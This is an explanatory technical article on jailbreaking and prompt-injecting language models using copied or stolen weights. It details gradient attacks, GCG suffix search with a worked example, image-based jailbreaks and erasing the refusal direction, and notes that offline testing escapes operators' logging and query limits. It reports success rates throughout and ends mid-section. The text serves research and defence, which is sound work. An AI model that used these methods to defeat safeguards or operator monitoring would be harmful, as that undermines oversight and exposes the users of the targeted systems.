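# Adversarial attacks on stolen or copied AI models with white-box access

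## What a copied model gives an attacker

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an attempt to find an input that makes the model do something its operator does not want. The search is much easier with a copy of the model. Typically, an organisation runs the target model and an outsider has a copy on their own hardware. The outsider may have stolen the copy, downloaded it from a developer who published it, or trained it to imitate the original. They search privately for an input that works on the copy, then send it to the target.

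The attacker wants to influence one particular running system. That system may be reading a company's email, screening files for malware, or operating someone's computer, and its owner has given it access and trust that the attacker's copy lacks.

Using a copied model to steer the original is a different problem from misusing the copy itself. A thief who only wants the model's abilities does not need a carefully designed input, because they can retrain the copy until it stops refusing. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists this retraining separately from input attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that such a thief can accept a retrained model that has lost much of its general competence, as long as it still provides the harmful information. Some thieves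 will never want to steer the original. For those who do, RAND's *Model Extraction* describes the stolen model as a safe training range, where an attacker can look for weaknesses before attacking the original.

### Tokens, weights and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. A refusal and a compliant answer are therefore two possible continuations of the same prompt, each with its own probability.

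Someone using a model through a chat window can't see its weights or activations. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has many billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed between conversations. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes while processing an input, so they change with every prompt.

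To attack a model systematically, the attacker picks a target output and defines a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing it. Suppose they want the reply to begin with a certain token, and the model gives that token a probability of one in a million. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is about 13.8. An input that raises the probability to 90% lowers the loss to about 0.1.

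The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each part of the input changes. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture of an airplane "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture slightly changes those percentages, and the attacker uses the gradient to choose a small change that makes "cat" more likely. If the classifier returns only the word "airplane", a tiny change usually has no visible effect, so the attacker doesn't know which changes to make. But hiding the percentages doesn't make the classifier more robust, as OpenAI points out, because it still mistakes the same pictures for cats. An attacker who has a similar model with a working gradient can use it to find many of those pictures.

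### Degrees of access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. One with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients and activations. Grey-box access falls in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of the training data, so a thief with only the weights would count as grey-box. But its discussion of white-box evasion attacks requires only knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. That definition is more useful here because computing a gradient with respect to the input doesn't require training data.

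For a long time, researchers used white-box attacks mostly to measure the worst case. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of software that detects malicious Android apps, considered it "not very likely" that a real attacker would learn a classifier's parameters, and assumed this knowledge to put an upper bound on the damage. That reasoning is weaker for language models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and NIST notes that these open models give attackers a feasible way to attack closed ones. An attacker who steals a model has the access that the worst case assumes. *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE, describes an adversary who takes the model away to build and verify attacks offline, where defenders can hardly detect the work.

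Two kinds of attack matter most against a language model. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the person typing. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for cases where a user overrides the operator's instructions. Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something else, such as a name. Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, takes the view that any input from a third party makes a system's behaviour untrustworthy,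 and reports that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage.

A copy is probably more useful for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An attacker who has an exact copy and wants forbidden information can retrain the copy to provide it. Jailbreaking the target is worthwhile mainly when the copy is only a weaker, related model, or when the target has tools and data that the copy lacks. A prompt injection does its harm inside someone else's system, which the attacker can't affect by retraining a copy.

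### Four advantages over ordinary access

NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on ordinary classifiers typically succeed with fewer than a thousand queries. A copy of the model gives the attacker four further advantages.

A copied model gives an attacker exact gradients. A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the model's scores change, but each query yields only a little information about an input that may have many thousands of adjustable parts. The operator can also make the estimate worse by withholding the scores. An attacker who has the weights can compute how the scores depend on all the parts at once, and the operator can't withhold the scores.

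An attacker with a copy of a model can run unlimited trials, and nobody logs them. The defences that NIST lists for deployed models include query limits, detection of suspicious queries, activity logs, identity checks and bans. These all depend on the attacker's traffic passing through the operator's servers. Using a copy to search for an effective input produces no such traffic, so the operator may have no chance to notice anything until the attacker submits the finished input.

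The attacker can also return the copy to the same state before every attempt. It has the same weights each time and no memory of earlier failures, so if the attacker also fixes the randomness in token sampling, any change in the output must come from the change in the input. A live service may change between attempts. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models silently, so researchers often cannot tell which version they have tested, and attackers using the public interface have the same problem. The copy becomes less useful over time, because it stays the same while the operator keeps changing the target model.

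Finally, the attacker can measure success before acting. They can run a finished input a thousand times, inside different surrounding text, and count how often it works. They can also measure how confident the model is in its wrong answer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues observed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013) that an input which only just crosses a classifier's decision boundary is a poor attack, since the defender can stop it by moving the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker keeps adjusting the input until the model is wrong with high confidence, which they can check on the copy. *Verify Attack*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, a public database of AI attack techniques, adds that an attacker who has verified an input can choose when to use it, or use it against many devices that all run the same model.

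A deployed model usually runs with instructions from its operator, and often with filters on its inputs and outputs. An attacker who stole only the weights has to guess at these.

Researchers have copied commercial systems and used the copies to attack the originals. NIST describes a team that trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. PromptRiskDB records a 2020 case in which a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a replica of public machine translation services by querying them, then used the replica to find inputs that made the real services swap chosen words or produce vulgar output.

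There is less evidence of criminals doing the same. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, and these simple techniques were apparently good enough.

### Early history

The idea of adversarial attacks is older than modern neural networks. NIST traces it to theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988 and to work by two groups in 2004, which showed that spammers could defeat the simple linear classifiers then used in spam filters. The modern field began in 2013, when two teams independently used gradients to construct inputs that fool a model.

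Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, attacked software that looks for malware in PDF files. They described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Capability mattered a good deal in practice because an attacker cannot easily remove content from a PDF without breaking it, so the team mostly had to add content. They tested an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier and one without it, who had to train a surrogate, or stand-in model, on similar data. They found the detectors easy to evade.

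Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a label of their choosing, and for every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of altered photographs of various subjects, the network labelled every one "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different examples.

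Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved each pixel value up or down, depending on the gradient, by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though it looked the same to a person.

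Their explanation was that networks behave too much like simple sums. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can nudge every value slightly in whichever direction helps, and the nudges accumulate. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and a nudge of 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. It remained unclear whether this was the full explanation, and work has continued for more than a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is one recent contribution.

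### Why language models changed the problem

In attacks on image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, commonly 8/255 of the full range, and succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Rando and colleagues argue that neither condition applies to language models, and that this is discouraging because the field had not solved the better-defined image problem.

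The limit on the input kept the picture recognisable, because a model that sees a dog after someone has painted a dog over a cat has not made a mistake. Jailbreaks need no such limit. The harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker may write a role-play, hold a long conversation or append a string of gibberish. Defenders therefore have no bounded set of inputs to test or to prove anything about. Rando and colleagues also note that preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be conceptually simpler than getting every label right, but they do not think this has made defences easier to build.

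Failure is also harder to define. Early studies searched the reply for certain phrases. Later ones mostly use another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful, and many of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless. An attack can also cause the judge to misclassify a reply. Published attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker intended, therefore depend heavily on who or what judges the replies. This is a bigger problem for researchers than for some attackers, because a person who wants a hidden instruction to trigger one specific action can check whether the copy takes that action without having to judge whether a reply is harmful.

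Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than image classifiers, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only replace one token with another. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random, and when they wrote in 2025, jailbreaks devised by hand still worked better than automated methods. For attacks on the language models of that time, more of a copy's usefulness came from private, repeatable trials than it had for attacks on image classifiers.

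## How gradients find an input that forces a chosen output

The search is simplest on inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as images, which a classifier receives as long lists of pixel values. Developers train the classifier by computing how its loss depends on each weight and then adjusting the weights. An attacker with a copy runs almost the same computation, but holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss depends on each pixel value. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel.

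### Small steps on images

The panda picture came from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It changes the picture once, by this rule:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, ∇L is the gradient, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. In this version L measures the model's error on the correct label, which the attacker wants to increase. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

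If each input value can change by at most ε, the way to raise a linear model's score the most is to move every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each move raises it by ε times the size of that weight, and all the moves together raise it by ε times the sum of |w|. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and an ε of 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.1. With 10,000 weights of size 0.1 and an ε of only 0.01, it rises by 10. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a rise from −5 to +5 takes the probability of the attacker's label from 0.7% to 99.3%.

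Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the 10,000 values moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.1, a hundredth of the shift from following the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel value by up to a quarter of its range, which left the digits readable to people. A deeper network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

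The method works on deep networks, but the linear explanation for its success is doubtful. Many networks are only piecewise linear, meaning that the output changes at a constant rate within a small region of inputs and at a different rate across the boundary. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. An attacker who takes one large step therefore relies on a gradient that may change before the step ends.

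The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This method is called projected gradient descent, and it is central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a paper on robust classifiers. The attacker applies a small sign step, moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range (the projection), and repeats. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with an ε of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53, and a fourth leaves it there. Later steps can lower it again if the gradient changes sign.

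An attacker on images doesn't need a lucky starting point for this search, even though the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a study of models that take both pictures and text, describes projected gradient descent as the standard attack for testing defences.

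### Why text is harder

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and everything after that is continuous arithmetic. Someone with the weights can therefore run gradient descent on the embeddings instead of swapping whole tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this relatively trivial. The attacker must then turn the optimised embeddings back into text for the target's public interface. This is difficult because the embeddings usually match no tokens, as *MixAT* (2025) also notes.

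Tokens are far apart compared with the steps of a gradient search. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives distances for BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair is 0.030 apart. The continuous changes in that study were 0.001 to 0.002, too small to turn one token into another.

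Rounding each optimised embedding to the nearest real token can make the attack fail. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attempt at this with embeddings that worked well before rounding. After rounding, the loss rose sharply and the attack stopped working because even the nearest tokens were too far from the optimised embeddings.

Searching the tokens directly is no easier without something to guide the search. A suffix is a string of tokens that the attacker adds to a prompt and optimises. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even trying every way to replace one token in a suffix of that length means running the model 640,000 times.

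By mid-2023 it was unclear whether chat models resisted these searches or the searches were weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They first ran the two leading text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, using up to 30 adversarial tokens. The better attack succeeded 8% of the time. They then built test problems to which they already knew an answer. After the word "Barack", for example, a model almost always predicts "Obama", but a few unusual contexts make it predict a closing bracket instead. The team tried huge numbers of contexts on GPT-2, an older and weaker model, to collect rare outputs that they knew some short input produced, then tested whether the attacks could find such an input. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA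 still failed on more than two-thirds.

So a failed attack was poor evidence that a model was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method might break text-only chat models too, and Zou and colleagues published such a method the following month.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), combines three older ideas: a computable loss, a quick estimate of which token swaps will lower it, and a check of that estimate.

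The attacker wants a full, harmful answer, but there are countless such answers and no simple way to score them all, so GCG tries to force the opening of the reply. The attacker writes a short affirmative phrase that repeats the request. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model starts with exactly that phrase. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the ones before. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the model produces it 0.45% of the time, and the loss is 5.40, most of which comes from the first token. The attacker can compute the loss in one run by feeding the model the desired opening and reading off the probability of each token.

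This token-forcing loss relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun, which it will probably do because a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening in ordinary text. Repeating the request in the target output also matters. Zou and colleagues point out that a search aimed only at a cheerful first word could find a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless.

To guess which swaps will help, GCG uses a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). *HotFlip* represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. Unlike a table lookup, multiplication has a gradient, so the attacker can treat the zeros and ones as if they varied smoothly and compute the gradient for each entry. This gives a number for every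 token in the vocabulary, whether or not it is in the prompt. The estimated effect of a swap is the new token's number minus the old token's.

One backward pass therefore gives a rough estimate for all 640,000 swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues used such estimates to fool a news classifier that read text letter by letter. Changing one letter in the word "mood" switched its label for a story about a South African township from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%.

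*AutoPrompt* (2020) added the check. It uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on them. But at each step it tries swaps at only one position in the prompt. GCG shortlists swaps for every position and tries a random sample from all of them. Zou and colleagues found that this small change made a surprisingly large difference for the same number of trial runs.

In the original setup, the suffix has 20 tokens and starts as arbitrary filler. The search runs for 500 iterations. Each iteration computes the gradient once and uses it to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the true loss, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. The published procedure makes the best swap in the batch even if it is worse than no swap, so the loss sometimes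 goes up.

### One iteration by hand

Take an invented model with a vocabulary of five words: moss, lamp, kite, drum and fern. The suffix has two tokens and currently reads "lamp drum". The loss is 5.40, as in the example above. The attacker computes the gradient and gets these made-up numbers:

| Token | Gradient, position 1 | Estimated change in loss | Gradient, position 2 | Estimated change in loss |
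|---|---|---|---|---|
| moss | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| lamp | 0.3 | 0 (current token) | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| kite | −1.7 | −2.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| drum | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.2 | 0 (current token) |
| fern | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.3 |

For kite in the first position, the estimate is −1.7 minus 0.3, or −2.0. If the attacker keeps the two swaps with the most negative gradients at each position, the shortlist is kite and moss for the first position, and fern and lamp for the second. Suppose the random batch contains three of these four swaps.

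The attacker now runs the model on all three. "Kite drum" had the best predicted loss, 3.4, but its true loss is 5.9, which is higher than the loss for "lamp drum". "Lamp fern" has a true loss of 4.9 and "moss drum" 4.1. The attacker keeps "moss drum", which raises the probability of the desired opening from 0.45% to about 1.7%. The old gradient approximated the loss near "lamp drum", so the next iteration starts by computing a new one.

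If the attacker had skipped the trial runs, they would have chosen "kite" and made the target output less likely. The gradient let them test only some of the eight possible swaps. Testing every swap would be easy in this example but infeasible with a real vocabulary.

### One suffix for many prompts

A suffix that works on only one request is of limited use, because the attacker has to run a new search for the next one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) had shown that a single short sequence could mislead a model on almost any input. In one test, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding a trigger reduced its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where the sentence did follow.

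Zou and colleagues build universal suffixes by attaching the same suffix to a set of different requests, each with its own desired opening, and adding up the losses. The gradient for a swap is the sum of its gradients over the requests, each rescaled first so that no single request dominates. The best swap is the one with the lowest total loss. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones than by using all the requests from the beginning.

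The same sum can include several models as well as several requests, if the models split text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues did this to attack commercial chatbots whose weights they didn't have.

An input that works across many prompts is probably most useful for prompt injection, where the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or what instructions the operator has added. An attacker with a copy of the model can optimise the input over many guesses at the surrounding text, then test it on guesses left out of the optimisation.

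### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

The 2023 experiments used the 7-billion-weight versions of Vicuna and of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse. Zou and colleagues wrote 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings, which they named AdvBench. They counted any reasonable attempt to comply with a request as a success, but the model had to output a string exactly, and the strings averaged 16 tokens. The table gives attack success rates for GCG and their version of AutoPrompt with the same number of trials.

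| Task | GCG, Vicuna | GCG, Llama 2 | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 88% | 57% | 25% | 3% |
| Separate suffix for each request | 99% | 56% | 95% | 45% |
| Universal suffix, on the 25 requests in the search | 100% | 88% | 96% | 36% |
| Universal suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% | 98% | 35% |

The exact strings are the best evidence of control because nobody has to judge whether the model complied. PEZ and GBDA, two methods that search continuous embeddings and convert the result to tokens, never produced an exact string on either model.

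Surprisingly, a single suffix for all requests worked better on Llama 2 than a separate suffix for each one. One likely reason is that separate suffixes require a successful search every time, while a universal suffix requires only one. The universal suffix also worked on new requests, which suggests that it made the model more willing to comply in general.

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) later got a wider range of results in *Beyond Suffixes*, where they ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests with Mistral, 91% with Vicuna, 45% with Qwen2.5, 40% with Llama 2 and 11% with DeepSeek's chat model, all open models of about the same size. Moving the optimised tokens from the end of the prompt to before the request raised the success rate to 60% on Qwen2.5 but lowered it to 71% on Mistral, so neither position was consistently better.

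### Images as a way around the vocabulary

Many language models now accept pictures, which again gives the attacker a continuous input. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues studied, a vision network turns the picture into embeddings, and the language model processes these alongside the word embeddings. The picture embeddings don't have to match any token, so an attacker can use a picture to supply the in-between values that a text box can't accept.

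An attacker can also adjust far more in an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, compared with 20 tokens in a GCG suffix.

Carlini and colleagues used ordinary projected gradient descent, with the gradient running from the first words of the reply back through the language model and the vision network to the pixels. The picture didn't have to look like anything, so they started from random noise and put no tight limit on the changes. They ran up to 500 steps per picture to try to make the models produce toxic phrases. The attack succeeded every time on all the models they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. It required only small changes to the starting noise, and the changes were smallest for LLaVA.

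The same team had tested text attacks, which mostly failed, and one of the language models behind these systems was Vicuna. This suggests that the safety training had not removed the harmful behaviour, and that the text attacks of the time could not trigger it.

Adversarial images can be universal too. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single image to make a model start its reply affirmatively whatever the question. The attack worked on up to 93% of harmful requests with some models.

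For someone with an exact copy of a model that accepts images, attacking through an image seems to be the easier method. But the target has to receive the image more or less intact, and a service may shrink or compress it first.

### Where the method goes wrong

These attacks force the opening of a reply as a proxy for forcing a useful answer, but a reply can open as intended and still not be useful. Carlini and colleagues saw this early on, when Vicuna produced the required swear word and then explained that it was only joking. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) studied the problem more systematically in *AdvPrefix*. They ran GCG with its original loss on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled 800 replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was a complete and realistic answer to the request, and about 90% of attacks failed on each model.

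The models failed in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but after the forced opening it nearly always gave an incomplete or irrelevant answer. In one reply to a request about planting a bomb on a plane, the model gave gardening advice.

As the loss fell further, refusals became rarer, but useless answers replaced them, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which amounts to a perfect attack by GCG's measure, but most of the answers were still no good. The weakness is in the loss, so a better search for the same opening wouldn't help much.

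Early studies that only searched replies for certain phrases often missed the problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so even an irrelevant reply, such as gardening advice, would count. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored GCG on 50 requests, both with such a list and with a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The success rate was 90% by the list and 34% by the model's judgment on Vicuna, 34% and 18% on Llama 2, and 74% and 28% on the newer Qwen3. They ran the search for only 250 iterations, so the gap between the measures is more informative than the rates themselves.

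Part of the gap may come from damage to the model's abilities. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable.

These objections matter less when the attacker wants an assistant to issue one particular command, because the attacker can use the entire command as the forced text and doesn't need the model to write anything useful after it. The exact-string results are the closest match to that case.

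The gradient estimate is another weak point. It predicts the effect of a tiny change, but a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1 in a single step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) notes that the estimate multiplies how well a swap lines up with the gradient by how far it moves the embedding, so a distant token can score highly even if it lines up poorly. The estimate is also least reliable for these long moves.

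Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how much the estimate helps. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, rather than to find jailbreaks, so their figures may not carry over to jailbreaks. Among the shortlisted swaps that improved the result, those with the best estimates were barely more common than those with the worst, though the biggest improvements tended to have good estimates. The method also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. Runs from the same starting text often ended in quite different places, unlike the image searches of Mądry and colleagues. An attacker with a copy can run the search again, and later methods improve both the estimate and the loss.

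GCG usually produces suffixes that are a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and different scripts, because nothing in the loss rewards readable text. Zou and colleagues did find meaningful fragments in some of theirs, including one that roughly told the model to restate the request, even though the search had started from filler. But a person would spot most of these strings at once, and so can a filter that measures how improbable text is. An attacker can add a penalty for improbable text to the loss, but in experiments by Cardoso and colleagues, the search got worse at its main task as they increased the penalty.

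## Later search methods, including attacks designed by AI

Most later methods change one or two parts of GCG: the rule for choosing swaps, how the search allocates its trials, or the loss. Others avoid gradients, or train a second model to write suffixes on demand. In 2026, researchers had AI agents redesign the search, and the agents' algorithms beat every published method they were compared with.

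### Better swaps and wider searches

*TAO-Attack* separates direction from distance to stop GCG from favouring distant tokens. For each position, the attacker first keeps the 256 tokens best aligned with the direction in which the loss falls fastest, regardless of distance. They then sample from these tokens, giving higher probability to those predicted to reduce the loss more.

The method also uses a new loss, because a model that gives the desired opening often goes on to refuse. The attacker collects three of the model's refusals and penalises suffixes that make a refusal likely after the opening. Once the model produces the opening, the loss penalises whatever the model currently writes next, so the search moves on to other continuations. The first penalty returns if the model starts refusing again.

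When both attacks started from the same filler text, *TAO-Attack* succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 7B, in 305 iterations on average, while I-GCG, an earlier refinement of GCG, succeeded on 68% in 604. Most of the improvement seems to come from the loss function. In a separate test of the components, the new swap rule raised success from 55% to 65%, and the refusal penalty then raised it to 100%. But that last step also dropped I-GCG's target wording, which has the model state that its answer is harmful, so part of the improvement may come from removing wording that made the attack harder.

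*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's swaps but divides the iterations among several suffixes. GCG follows one suffix for 500 iterations, so a poor early choice can spoil the rest of the search. The new method makes ten runs of 30 iterations, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more each, for the same total of 500.

Average loss can be misleading when choosing suffixes that have to work on many requests. A suffix with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 on four requests has a lower average than one with 1.1 on all four, but it probably fails on the last request. Xiao and colleagues therefore favour suffixes that get many requests below a loss threshold, and rank these partly by their average loss on the hardest half of the requests.

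The new ranking raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 43.7% to 78.7%. Using it only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%, so GCG had apparently been finding better suffixes than it returned. The search also took 195 minutes instead of 471, which is hard to explain because both versions make 500 updates. The test prompts specified how the model should begin its answer, so the success rates aren't comparable with those from other studies.

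Soft-GCG, introduced by Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replaces swaps with gradual changes. It keeps a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. As the search proceeds, it forces each mixture to concentrate on one token, so that replacing the mixture with its heaviest token at the end should change little. On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and succeeded more often. But the paper counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Even by that generous measure, the method worked on 58% of requests to the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, 34% to the 4-billion version and none to the 12-billion version.

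### Aiming at refusal inside the model

An attacker with the weights can also define a loss on the model's activations, if they know which ones matter. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusals depend on one direction in the space of possible activations. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives the direction.

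Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number is related to refusal. Erasing this direction turns an activation of (4.6, 3) into (0, 3). The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers, and the direction can involve all of them.

The team computed a direction for each layer and several token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga, which one model refused with a warning that yoga could be dangerous.

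An adversarial suffix can have an effect similar to erasing activations, which an attacker can't do inside a model that someone else runs. Arditi and colleagues added one such suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The refusal signal fell to about its level for harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the harmful request, but they shifted towards the adversarial suffix when it was present. The study tested one suffix on one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

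*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. It finds that they have different directions, but that pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that a model may still register a request as harmful even when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

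Cakar and colleagues turned the refusal direction into a loss for GCG. The loss grows with the square of the activations' component along that direction and is zero when that component is absent. Unlike ordinary GCG, this method doesn't require the attacker to choose an opening for the reply. In tests on Llama 2 7B with 200 iterations, the best version averaged the loss over every layer and token. With its suffix, 91% of replies contained no refusal phrase, compared with 76% for ordinary GCG and 39% with no suffix.

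One judge model classified only 9% of these replies as unsafe and another only 1%, compared with 54% and 62% when the direction was erased inside the model. So the suffix removed the usual refusal phrases without getting the model to do what was asked, much as GCG often forces the first words of a reply but gets a useless answer. A longer search might do better, but the evidence that this kind of jailbreak works is still weak.

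An attacker can also use an internal loss just to find a better starting point for an ordinary search. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) applies this to models given extra training to resist prompt injection. The attacker first runs GCG with a loss based on the model's attention to the injected instruction, then switches to the usual loss for the desired output.

### Rewarding the whole answer

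*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) deals with useless answers more directly, by scoring the answer itself. In each iteration, the attack collects up to four answers to the current prompt: the model's most likely answer, a random one, the most likely harmful one so far, and one that starts with the kind of opening that GCG would try to force. A judge model scores each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

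The loss then uses REINFORCE, a standard formula from reinforcement learning. Each answer's weight is roughly its own score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The attacker multiplies the logarithm of each answer's probability by its weight, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Lowering this loss makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The search can abandon the original opening if the model complies in some other way.

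The team compared the two losses on 200 harmful requests, with GCG's other settings unchanged:

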